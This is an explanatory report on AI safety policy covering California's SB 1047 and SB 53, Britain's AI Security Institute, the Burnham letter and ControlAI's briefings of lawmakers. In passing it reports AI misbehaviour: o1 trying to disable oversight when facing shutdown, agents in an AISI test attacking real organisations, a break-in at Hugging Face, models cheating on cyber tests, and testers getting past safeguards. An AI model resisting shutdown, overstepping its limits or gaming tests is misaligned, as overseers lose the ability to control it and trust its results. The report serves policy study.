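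Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The best evidence for such a distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance, and people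 in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is fairly good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about Congress, because a survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, while a committee chair has to choose which bill gets the next hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

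The record of lawmaking is mixed. The critics can point to the EU code of practice, whose drafters kept loss of control on the compulsory list of risks and took large-scale discrimination off it. But in Congress, the law that best matches the Senate roadmap, the Take It Down Act, deals with a harm that was already common. Venkatasubramanian's "one shot" was also too pessimistic. Congress has kept returning to AI since 2023, although it has passed very little about either kind of risk.

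## California's expert working group and the second attempt at a frontier AI law

Unlike Congress, California has passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first attempt, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and signed a much narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. In between, a group of academics wrote a report for him on how to regulate frontier AI, and SB 53 drew on it. The report probably made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill, but where the academics' advice clashed with what technology companies wanted, the companies mostly got their way.

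### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down the models they controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and let the state sue them for breaking the rules. It would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

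Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In August, according to Bustamante, Wiener took advice from industry and cut a proposed state agency and a penalty for perjury. Anthropic, which had suggested several of the amendments, then said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs". Elon Musk also supported the bill, a move Fortune (2024) called unexpected.

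Meta and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, argued that the bill would stifle innovation. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz worried that its liability rules would hurt start-ups. Some opponents also said developers could go to jail if somebody misused their products, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading. Other critics thought the bill focused on far-off disasters and neglected privacy and misinformation, though the Los Angeles Times (2024) pointed out that the legislature had other bills on those subjects.

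The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom explained his veto in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people used a model for anything risky. He also wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of what AI systems can do and how that is changing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

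### The working group

Newsom announced the same day that he had enlisted experts to help. Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs the Stanford institute that ran the 2022 boot camp for congressional staff; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that summer.

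All 23 contributors came from those three institutions. No company had a seat, whereas industry had held half the seats in the EU's 2018 expert group. One writer, Deborah Raji, had told Politico in 2023 that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from present harms.

Newsom asked for advice on guardrails that would "minimize material risks" from generative AI. The group chose to focus on frontier models, leaving out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, and took no position on any bill. It ran no experiments. It relied on an international scientific report led by Bengio for its account of what AI can do and how it might cause harm, and added historical case studies.

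The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. It received more than 60, at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society, and summarised them without naming anyone. Several commenters wanted clearer definitions, and some protested that AI companies were more open about safety than the tobacco and oil companies in the case studies.

The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June with new evidence on weapons and loss of control. In May, for example, Anthropic had put extra safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

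### What the report argued

Bommasani and colleagues rejected reading Newsom's demand for empirical evidence as a reason to wait until AI had hurt somebody. They argued that evidence also includes simulations, tests designed to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with history. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause terrible harm.

The working group described the evidence for loss of control as unclear but growing. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight 5% of the time when it was led to believe it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. Experts interpreted such results very differently, some expecting large-scale harm within months and others not for decades. The group therefore favoured laws that would produce better evidence.

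The historical case studies are less convincing than the tests. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer, oil companies accurately modelled global warming while publicly stressing doubt, and engineers warned about internet security long before a self-copying program infected 5–10% of connected machines in a day in 1988. The warnings were right in each case, but a fair comparison would also include feared disasters that never happened. This gap matters less because the group mainly recommended disclosure, which does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, but it would make the case studies a poor basis for banning a model.

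The report cites a transparency index on which 14 large developers averaged 31% for what they published about measures to reduce risk and 15% for what they published about the effects of their models after release. The group wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices, security and testing. It called this approach "trust but verify", and the verification required outsiders. Independent researchers would get legal protection, since companies could ban them for probing a model's flaws. So would whistleblowers, possibly including those who report something dangerous but legal, such as a company ignoring its own safety policy.

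The group also proposed a government system for reporting incidents. Developers would have to report, and users could choose to. The state would start with a short list of harms and extend it as it learned more. The group acknowledged that people often fail to report even when the law requires it.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy cautioned against using a company's size to decide whether a law covers it, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. The report accepted computing power as a first filter, but not as the only criterion. It considered test results and a model's actual effects on society more promising, although both are difficult to measure. It also said the state would need a way to change whichever measure it chose.

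### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had SB 53, a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing, under way. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the report appeared, he expanded the bill to cover safety plans and incident reports, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That month an Assembly committee added compulsory audits from 2030, expressly to carry out the working group's advice on outside assessment.

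The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed its removal among a dozen or so cuts and changes made "to address opposition concerns". The last column of the table separates these concessions from changes that follow the report.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group's report | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Origin of the change |
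|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Avoid thresholds based on company size; do not use computing power alone | Developers using more than 10^26 computing operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Concession: the revenue limit had been $100 million |
| Updating the threshold | A state board could change it | Build in a way to change it | A state department advises the legislature each year | Concession: the attorney general lost the power to adjust it |
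| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Publish safety and security practices | Write, follow and publish | Follows the report, though SB 1047 had much the same duty |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No recommendation | No ban | Concession after the veto |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut models down | No recommendation | No duty | Concession after the veto |
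| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Independent assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Concession, against the report |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public can report too | Mostly follows the report; late cuts narrowed the definition |
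| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Protect them; consider including contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Follows the report in part; dropping contractors was a concession |
| Largest fine | A share of the model's training cost | No recommendation | $1 million | Concession: it had been $10 million |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Outside its scope | Yes, if the state funds it | No change |

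It is difficult to find out who asked for each cut. When the San Francisco Public Press investigated the weaker whistleblower rules, the committee released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, using an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them. Wiener told the paper he could not recall key details.

The law still covers loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. The Senate's 2024 roadmap had only encouraged committees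 to study such dangers.

### Did the report make the law possible?

Wiener says SB 53 enacts the group's recommendations, and the timing supports his claim. The report also improved the bill's chances with Newsom, who would have found it awkward to veto legislation based on advice he had asked for.

Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain why he signed SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, and both complaints apply equally to SB 53. The working group could answer only his demand for evidence, so something else must have changed.

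The most obvious change was in the bill, SB 53, which did not ban any model or create a new regulator. Its largest fine was at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company subject to the main duties. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for choosing disclosure over rigid technical rules. The group's emphasis on transparency gave Wiener a respectable reason to narrow the bill. The group had also wanted outside assessment, but that was dropped as soon as opponents objected.

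Companies had also become easier to persuade. Transformer noted that most frontier developers other than Meta had signed the EU's code of practice, which already required them to write safety plans, though not to publish them in full. Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse SB 53, according to Terms.Law (2026). Trade groups still complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, but they mostly took their complaints to Wiener's office rather than to newspapers. The 13 experts who drafted the EU code therefore deserve part of the credit, alongside California's working group.

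Federal inaction is a weaker explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he cited the lack of a comprehensive federal framework when he signed, but there had been no such framework when he vetoed the earlier bill either. Since the veto, President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Wiener expanded his bill eight days after that vote, and would have had much less reason to do so if the ban had passed.

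A legislature can pass a bill like SB 53 without a comparable report from the governor's experts, as New York's did in 2025. In California, the report probably affected the contents of SB 53 more than Newsom's decision to sign it. Without the report, he might still have signed a light disclosure law, but perhaps one with a weaker system for reporting incidents.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within weeks OpenAI became the first company accused of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in its own safety plan. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the plan required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed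 the model could not do. It conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have broken its safety plan without breaking any law aimed at frontier AI, so critics now have a law to cite. But the company writes the plan and is the first to interpret it, and the provision for an auditor, who might have given a second opinion, was removed from the bill in 2025.

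Outsiders know even less about incidents, because reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public records requests and the office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The legal definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or leads to catastrophic harm. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California about it, even though the European Commission was asking questions about it.

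*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, argues that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen outside evaluation and prepare a response to AI that automates AI research. Scott Singer, a lead writer of the working group's report, was also the guide's lead writer. Cuéllar contributed to the guide and has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates. Another contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they are not evidence of bias in the work because they came after it was finished.

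California is returning to some of the ideas it dropped. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may carry out an AI audit but don't require developers to have one. Nine days later he ordered officials to speed up the work and convened another expert group to recommend stronger safety laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that his order also raises the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies and of a "kill switch" that the government can verify. Newsom had vetoed a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

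### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried several times to pre-empt state AI laws, meaning to stop states from making their own rules. After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute. SB 53 remains in force.

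Federal pressure can weaken or stop state AI legislation without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). New York and Illinois, however, have enacted frontier AI laws.

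Technology companies say they need one national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The working group had cited tobacco, where weak federal rules overrode stronger state ones, as a reason for caution. California is not wholly consistent on this point, since SB 53 stops its own cities from regulating frontier models.

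The June 2026 draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia was still objecting to a three-year limit on 1 December, when he told a Washington panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

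Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would stop California from requiring audits, even if Newsom's new expert group recommends them. Under the change Trahan proposed in November, the state could require them as long as its rules protected people better than the federal ones.

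## Britain's AI Security Institute: bringing researchers into government

The British government hired its experts, whereas the academics who advised California wrote one report and kept their university jobs. The British experts work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests frontier models and has now served three prime ministers. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the latest, Andy Burnham, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day he read parts of the letter aloud to MPs and promised to seek an international agreement. But AISI still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model for testing.

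### A start-up inside government

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in the field. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), a progress report he wrote that October, gives the total as 50 years after 11 weeks and 150 years after 18.

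This is a rough measure of hiring. Fifteen people with ten years of experience each score the same as 50 people with three, and the total doesn't show whether they have found anything out. The Taskforce also had 11 partner organisations, including Apollo Research, which was helping it study how people might lose control of AI. It had helped to launch a supercomputer project in Bristol and prepared demonstrations for the first global AI Safety Summit, with loss of control as one of four themes. In June, several large companies had promised it early access to their models, and it was still working with them to secure that access.

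Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of the job. The Taskforce could not match company pay, so it offered researchers the mission of building the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Most of its recruitment was unlike ordinary civil service hiring. The Taskforce took expressions of interest through an online form and advertised on LinkedIn, and AI researchers urged their contacts to apply. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing artificial general intelligence. Rumman Chowdhury, who had run an ethics team at Twitter, joined to work on harms to society.

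On 2 November 2023, as the summit ended, Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Hogarth stayed as chair, and the Taskforce's external advisers stayed too. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes these advisers as "heavyweights" in fields from national security to computer science. They include Yoshua Bengio, and the institute provided the secretariat for his international scientific report on AI.

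The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Loss of control was one of its four priorities for testing. Researchers would examine whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to people's attempts to intervene. They might also track whether AI could help create more powerful AI, a question that became the main subject of the letter to Burnham three years later.

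The founding paper also welcomed offers from companies and civil society groups to second staff to the institute. In the United States, the main law on lending staff to federal agencies does not allow loans from companies. An engineer on loan from an AI company would know its models better than almost anyone in government, but would have a conflict of interest in testing them.

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, had appointed Leung chief technology officer and was opening a San Francisco office to recruit more staff, according to techUK's *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. The AI Security Institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

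### How findings reach ministers

In the winter of 2023–24, the institute began testing models before their release. Late in 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's researchers measure, for example, how well a model can carry out a cyberattack and how easily they can get round the model's safeguards. The tests show the company what to fix and give ministers early notice of what new models can do.

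Ministers drew directly on at least one AISI evaluation. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step cyberattacks. In an open letter that month, *AI cyber threats*, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that new models could do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. The Record reported that they cited AISI's evaluation. A letter takes the government little effort, but ministers would have had a hard time judging Anthropic's description of its own product without AISI's evaluation.

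AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of results for the public. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%. On software tasks that take a person an hour, models succeeded more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier. Safeguards had also improved. AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way round a model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation of models, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

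The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stresses that the report makes no policy recommendations and does not assess the real-world risks of AI. This restraint probably helps AISI keep the trust of companies and ministers, but it also makes it easy to welcome the findings without acting on them.

AISI found early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but only in controlled experiments, and no model it tested had behaved harmfully of its own accord. Less than a year later, in the summer of 2026, that changed when AI agents in a routine AISI cybersecurity test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents included Anthropic's Mythos 5, which attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). AISI published an incident report, an investigation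 of the model's behaviour and an update on its own security, which said that work remained to be done. Such an accident is embarrassing for a safety tester, though the institute did at least disclose it.

Leung gave AISI a third way to reach ministers. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made her his AI adviser while she remained the institute's chief technology officer. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) says she would split her time between the two jobs and report directly to Starmer and the technology secretary. An American fellow usually works for one legislator or one agency, whereas Leung could take a test result straight to the head of government. She was also supposed to help Britain benefit from AI, so Starmer got advice on its dangers and opportunities from the same person.

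Parliament hears about AISI's work mostly through ministers. The AI minister was asked how departments were coordinating their preparations for a loss of control over AI. The minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), pointed to the institute's research. Committees that want to question AISI directly can wait a long time. In July 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting and got no definite reply for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told AISI's director that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament.

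### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He had set up a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

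The main work the institute dropped was on discrimination. Its priorities in 2023 had included bias and other harms to society, but Kyle wrote that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with elsewhere. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the turn towards defence, arguing that frontier models themselves threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

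AISI continued to work on loss of control after the change. At the end of his letter, Kyle wrote that the government could not ignore possible danger from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. That July AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research into making AI behave as its designers intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and was supporting 60 projects. AISI has also continued some of its research on society, studying how chatbots persuade people and whether they flatter them.

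The drafters of the EU code of practice made a similar choice between loss of control and discrimination at about the same time. Britain's case gives some support to critics who expected long-term risk to push out present harms. But the harms that gained most from Kyle's changes, such as fraud and child abuse, are also present ones.

### The letter to Burnham

The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warns mainly that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this is speeding up development. At the extreme, AI could build better AI with no people involved, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

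The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it if development continues on its current course. They were also highly uncertain how far research would be automated, but The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were firmer about safety techniques, and saw "no reliable evidence" that the current ones would be adequate for much more capable systems.

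Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarised the evidence behind these statements. Under human supervision, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

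De Zoete and Burnikell thought even partial automation was dangerous. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments could find out late what AI can do.

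The directors gave reasons why they might be wrong. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of their figures were the companies' own internal estimates. This is the more serious weakness, because AISI can test a model itself but has to rely largely on what a company reports about the speed of its internal research. Six days of work by agents also measures activity, and the resulting models may not improve nearly as fast.

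For a prime minister, the most important point was probably De Zoete and Burnikell's warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only after it had begun. California's working group had made much the same case against waiting for proof of harm. This argument alone could justify action against almost any imagined danger, but the directors could also point to a trend that had changed a great deal in six months.

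### Burnham's response

On Monday 30 November, Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons' specialist committees. He read several passages from the letter, including the words about uncertainty, and the government published the whole text at his request.

LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham told the MPs AI could be "a major force for good" with the right guardrails. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet, and said he was now extremely relieved that he had. His statement that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" was stronger than the language of AISI's directors, who had described a possibility about which they were highly uncertain.

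He announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and a plan for an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree it at a summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, during Britain's presidency. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four "guardrails" for it:

- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
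- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the summit. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and he offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

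The second and third guardrails resemble duties that the EU already imposes on developers of the most capable models, but Burnham asked companies to be transparent, and the standards AISI is drafting are voluntary. The compact would also need President Trump's support, which looks unlikely. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call the same day Burnham made it.

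### Cyberattacks, company warnings and the letter

A cyberattack the previous Thursday had also given Burnham reason to talk about AI that Monday. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most benefits, had taken online services down because of it. He told the committee that the attack was "AI-enabled" and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

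The evidence about the DWP attack was thin. Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Nobody in government explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The centre had also said that the wider wave of AI-assisted attacks exploited no new weaknesses. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

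Company leaders also issued warnings. On the same Monday, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the US government to have the power to halt development of dangerous models. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. These essays came too late to have shaped Burnham's plans, but he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on the Saturday, the day before the date on AISI's letter.

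| What Burnham announced | Most likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation of the DWP attack and a review of all departments' cyber defences | The attack | Both are direct responses to it |
| An amendment to a cybersecurity bill, promising to review whether it should cover government services | The attack | It concerns the kind of service that the attackers hit |
| The principle that people must keep control of AI | AISI and the company leaders | Ministers called the attack deliberate and malicious, so it was a case of misuse |
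| New standards for discussion before the Miami meeting | AISI | It had set out early ideas on good practice for developers on 12 October |
| The AI cabinet committee | Unclear | It could deal with both cyberattacks and loss of control |
| The Manchester Compact | Unclear | The G20 presidency provided the occasion, and a former minister, Darren Jones, had already called for a treaty |

The letter probably changed less than the sequence of events suggests. It was dated Sunday, and a government does not usually plan a cabinet committee and an international compact overnight. Burnham had probably decided on much of this already and used the letter to explain it to MPs. But Downing Street said he was also drawing on conversations with AISI over the previous few days, so the institute's private advice may have mattered more than its letter.

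Burnham's views had changed. At Prime Minister's Questions in September, he faced questions about AI after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and might also help solve them. By the end of November, he was talking about AI that might improve itself beyond human control. The DWP attack can't explain that shift, although it gave him a bigger audience.

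### Testing by permission

The institute's founding paper states that it is not a regulator and has no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Developers choose whether to let AISI test their models, and the weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain had the best-funded institute of its kind in the world, that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before. The reply did not explain what the government could do when a company refused testing.

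The White House later wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. AISI's access therefore depends on the US government as well as the companies.

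Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. The measures Burnham announced in November included no power to compel testing.

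A voluntary system is least dependable when a company has something to hide, but a law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to reach a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. AISI's directors were most worried about learning of those models too late. The institute says its close relations with companies also give it "privileged access to their development approaches", which might be harder to get from a company that saw it as an enforcer. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

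Even with access, researchers can get unreliable results. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of cyberattack ability. A model that finds a way round a task may look more capable than it is, so researchers have to check how it got its answer as well as whether the answer was right.

### Advisers who move to and from industry

AISI needs people with first-hand knowledge of frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies it tests. Leung, who came from OpenAI, is the kind of hire the Taskforce set out to make. Moves from AISI to the companies are harder to judge, because a company may be paying for contacts and inside knowledge as well as skill.

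Sunak told The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework". He has also become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs concluded in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions in office, which had affected the whole sector and not Anthropic in particular. But it noted that he had introduced policies that people could see as beneficial to a company like Anthropic.

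Matt Clifford's case is more difficult because his roles overlap. A former AI adviser to the prime minister, he chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 Anthropic appointed him to what Onwurah called a "global lobbying role", and he intended to remain ARIA's chair. In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it, and how ARIA would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

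She also asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal, where a person stays out of the affected decisions. Recusal works well when conflicts are rare, but Clifford's might not be, because so much of ARIA's research involves AI. Some of the links are already close, since ARIA and Anthropic both back AISI's Alignment Project.

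## One-to-one briefings of British parliamentarians on extinction risk

AISI advises ministers from inside government. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, had no such access and began by emailing backbench MPs and peers it had never met. It asked each for a meeting, and then asked them to sign a public statement about AI and extinction. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of Britain's parliaments had signed. One supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has since introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. The government does not back the bill, which is very unlikely to become law.

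### From a cold email to a draft bill

The fullest account of the method is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), written by a ControlAI policy adviser who used it. She recalls that she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. She then wrote to people without a known interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. If someone didn't answer, she kept writing. Nobody got angry, and some people thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

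A briefing takes about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. It is private, like the briefings AI companies gave to congressional staff, but at the end ControlAI asks the member to sign a public statement. García Martínez prints the statement, which has three short paragraphs, in full in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. In the first paragraph, the signatories say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the second, they welcome specialised AI, for example in medicine, and warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. In the third, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

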